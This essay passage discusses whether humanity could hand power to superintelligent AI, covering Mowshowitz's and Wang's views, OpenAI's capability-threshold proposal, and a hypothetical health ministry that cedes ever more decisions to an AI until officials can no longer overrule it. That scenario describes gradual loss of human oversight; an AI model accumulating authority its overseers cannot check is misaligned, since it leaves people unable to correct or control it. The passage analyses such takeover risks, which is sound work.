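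Mowshowitz thinks the more serious problem is that no company has a good plan for avoiding a handover. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligence, would be unstable or worse. Wang's own comments give Mowshowitz some support. Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that in the same month Wang rejected a handover, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a system 1,000 times as capable as people.

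OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence can get ahead of people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and the limits could rise as people became more capable and safety methods improved. The plan requires the leading developers to accept common standards, since one that refused could overtake the rest. The objection in *Obsolete* is that a truly democratic process would first decide whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody has voted on that.

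Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works for a single decision but is harder to maintain over many years. Suppose a health ministry lets an AI schedule operations, then choose which treatments to fund, and finally set the whole budget, because it does each job better than officials did. Each step only gives the AI another task, but by the end the ministers may not understand its work well enough to overrule it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people won't understand finance, politics or science.

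Governments could create a world designer by deliberately giving one superintelligence authority over the world's main institutions. Thousands of separate handovers of power to different AI systems would not produce a single planner.
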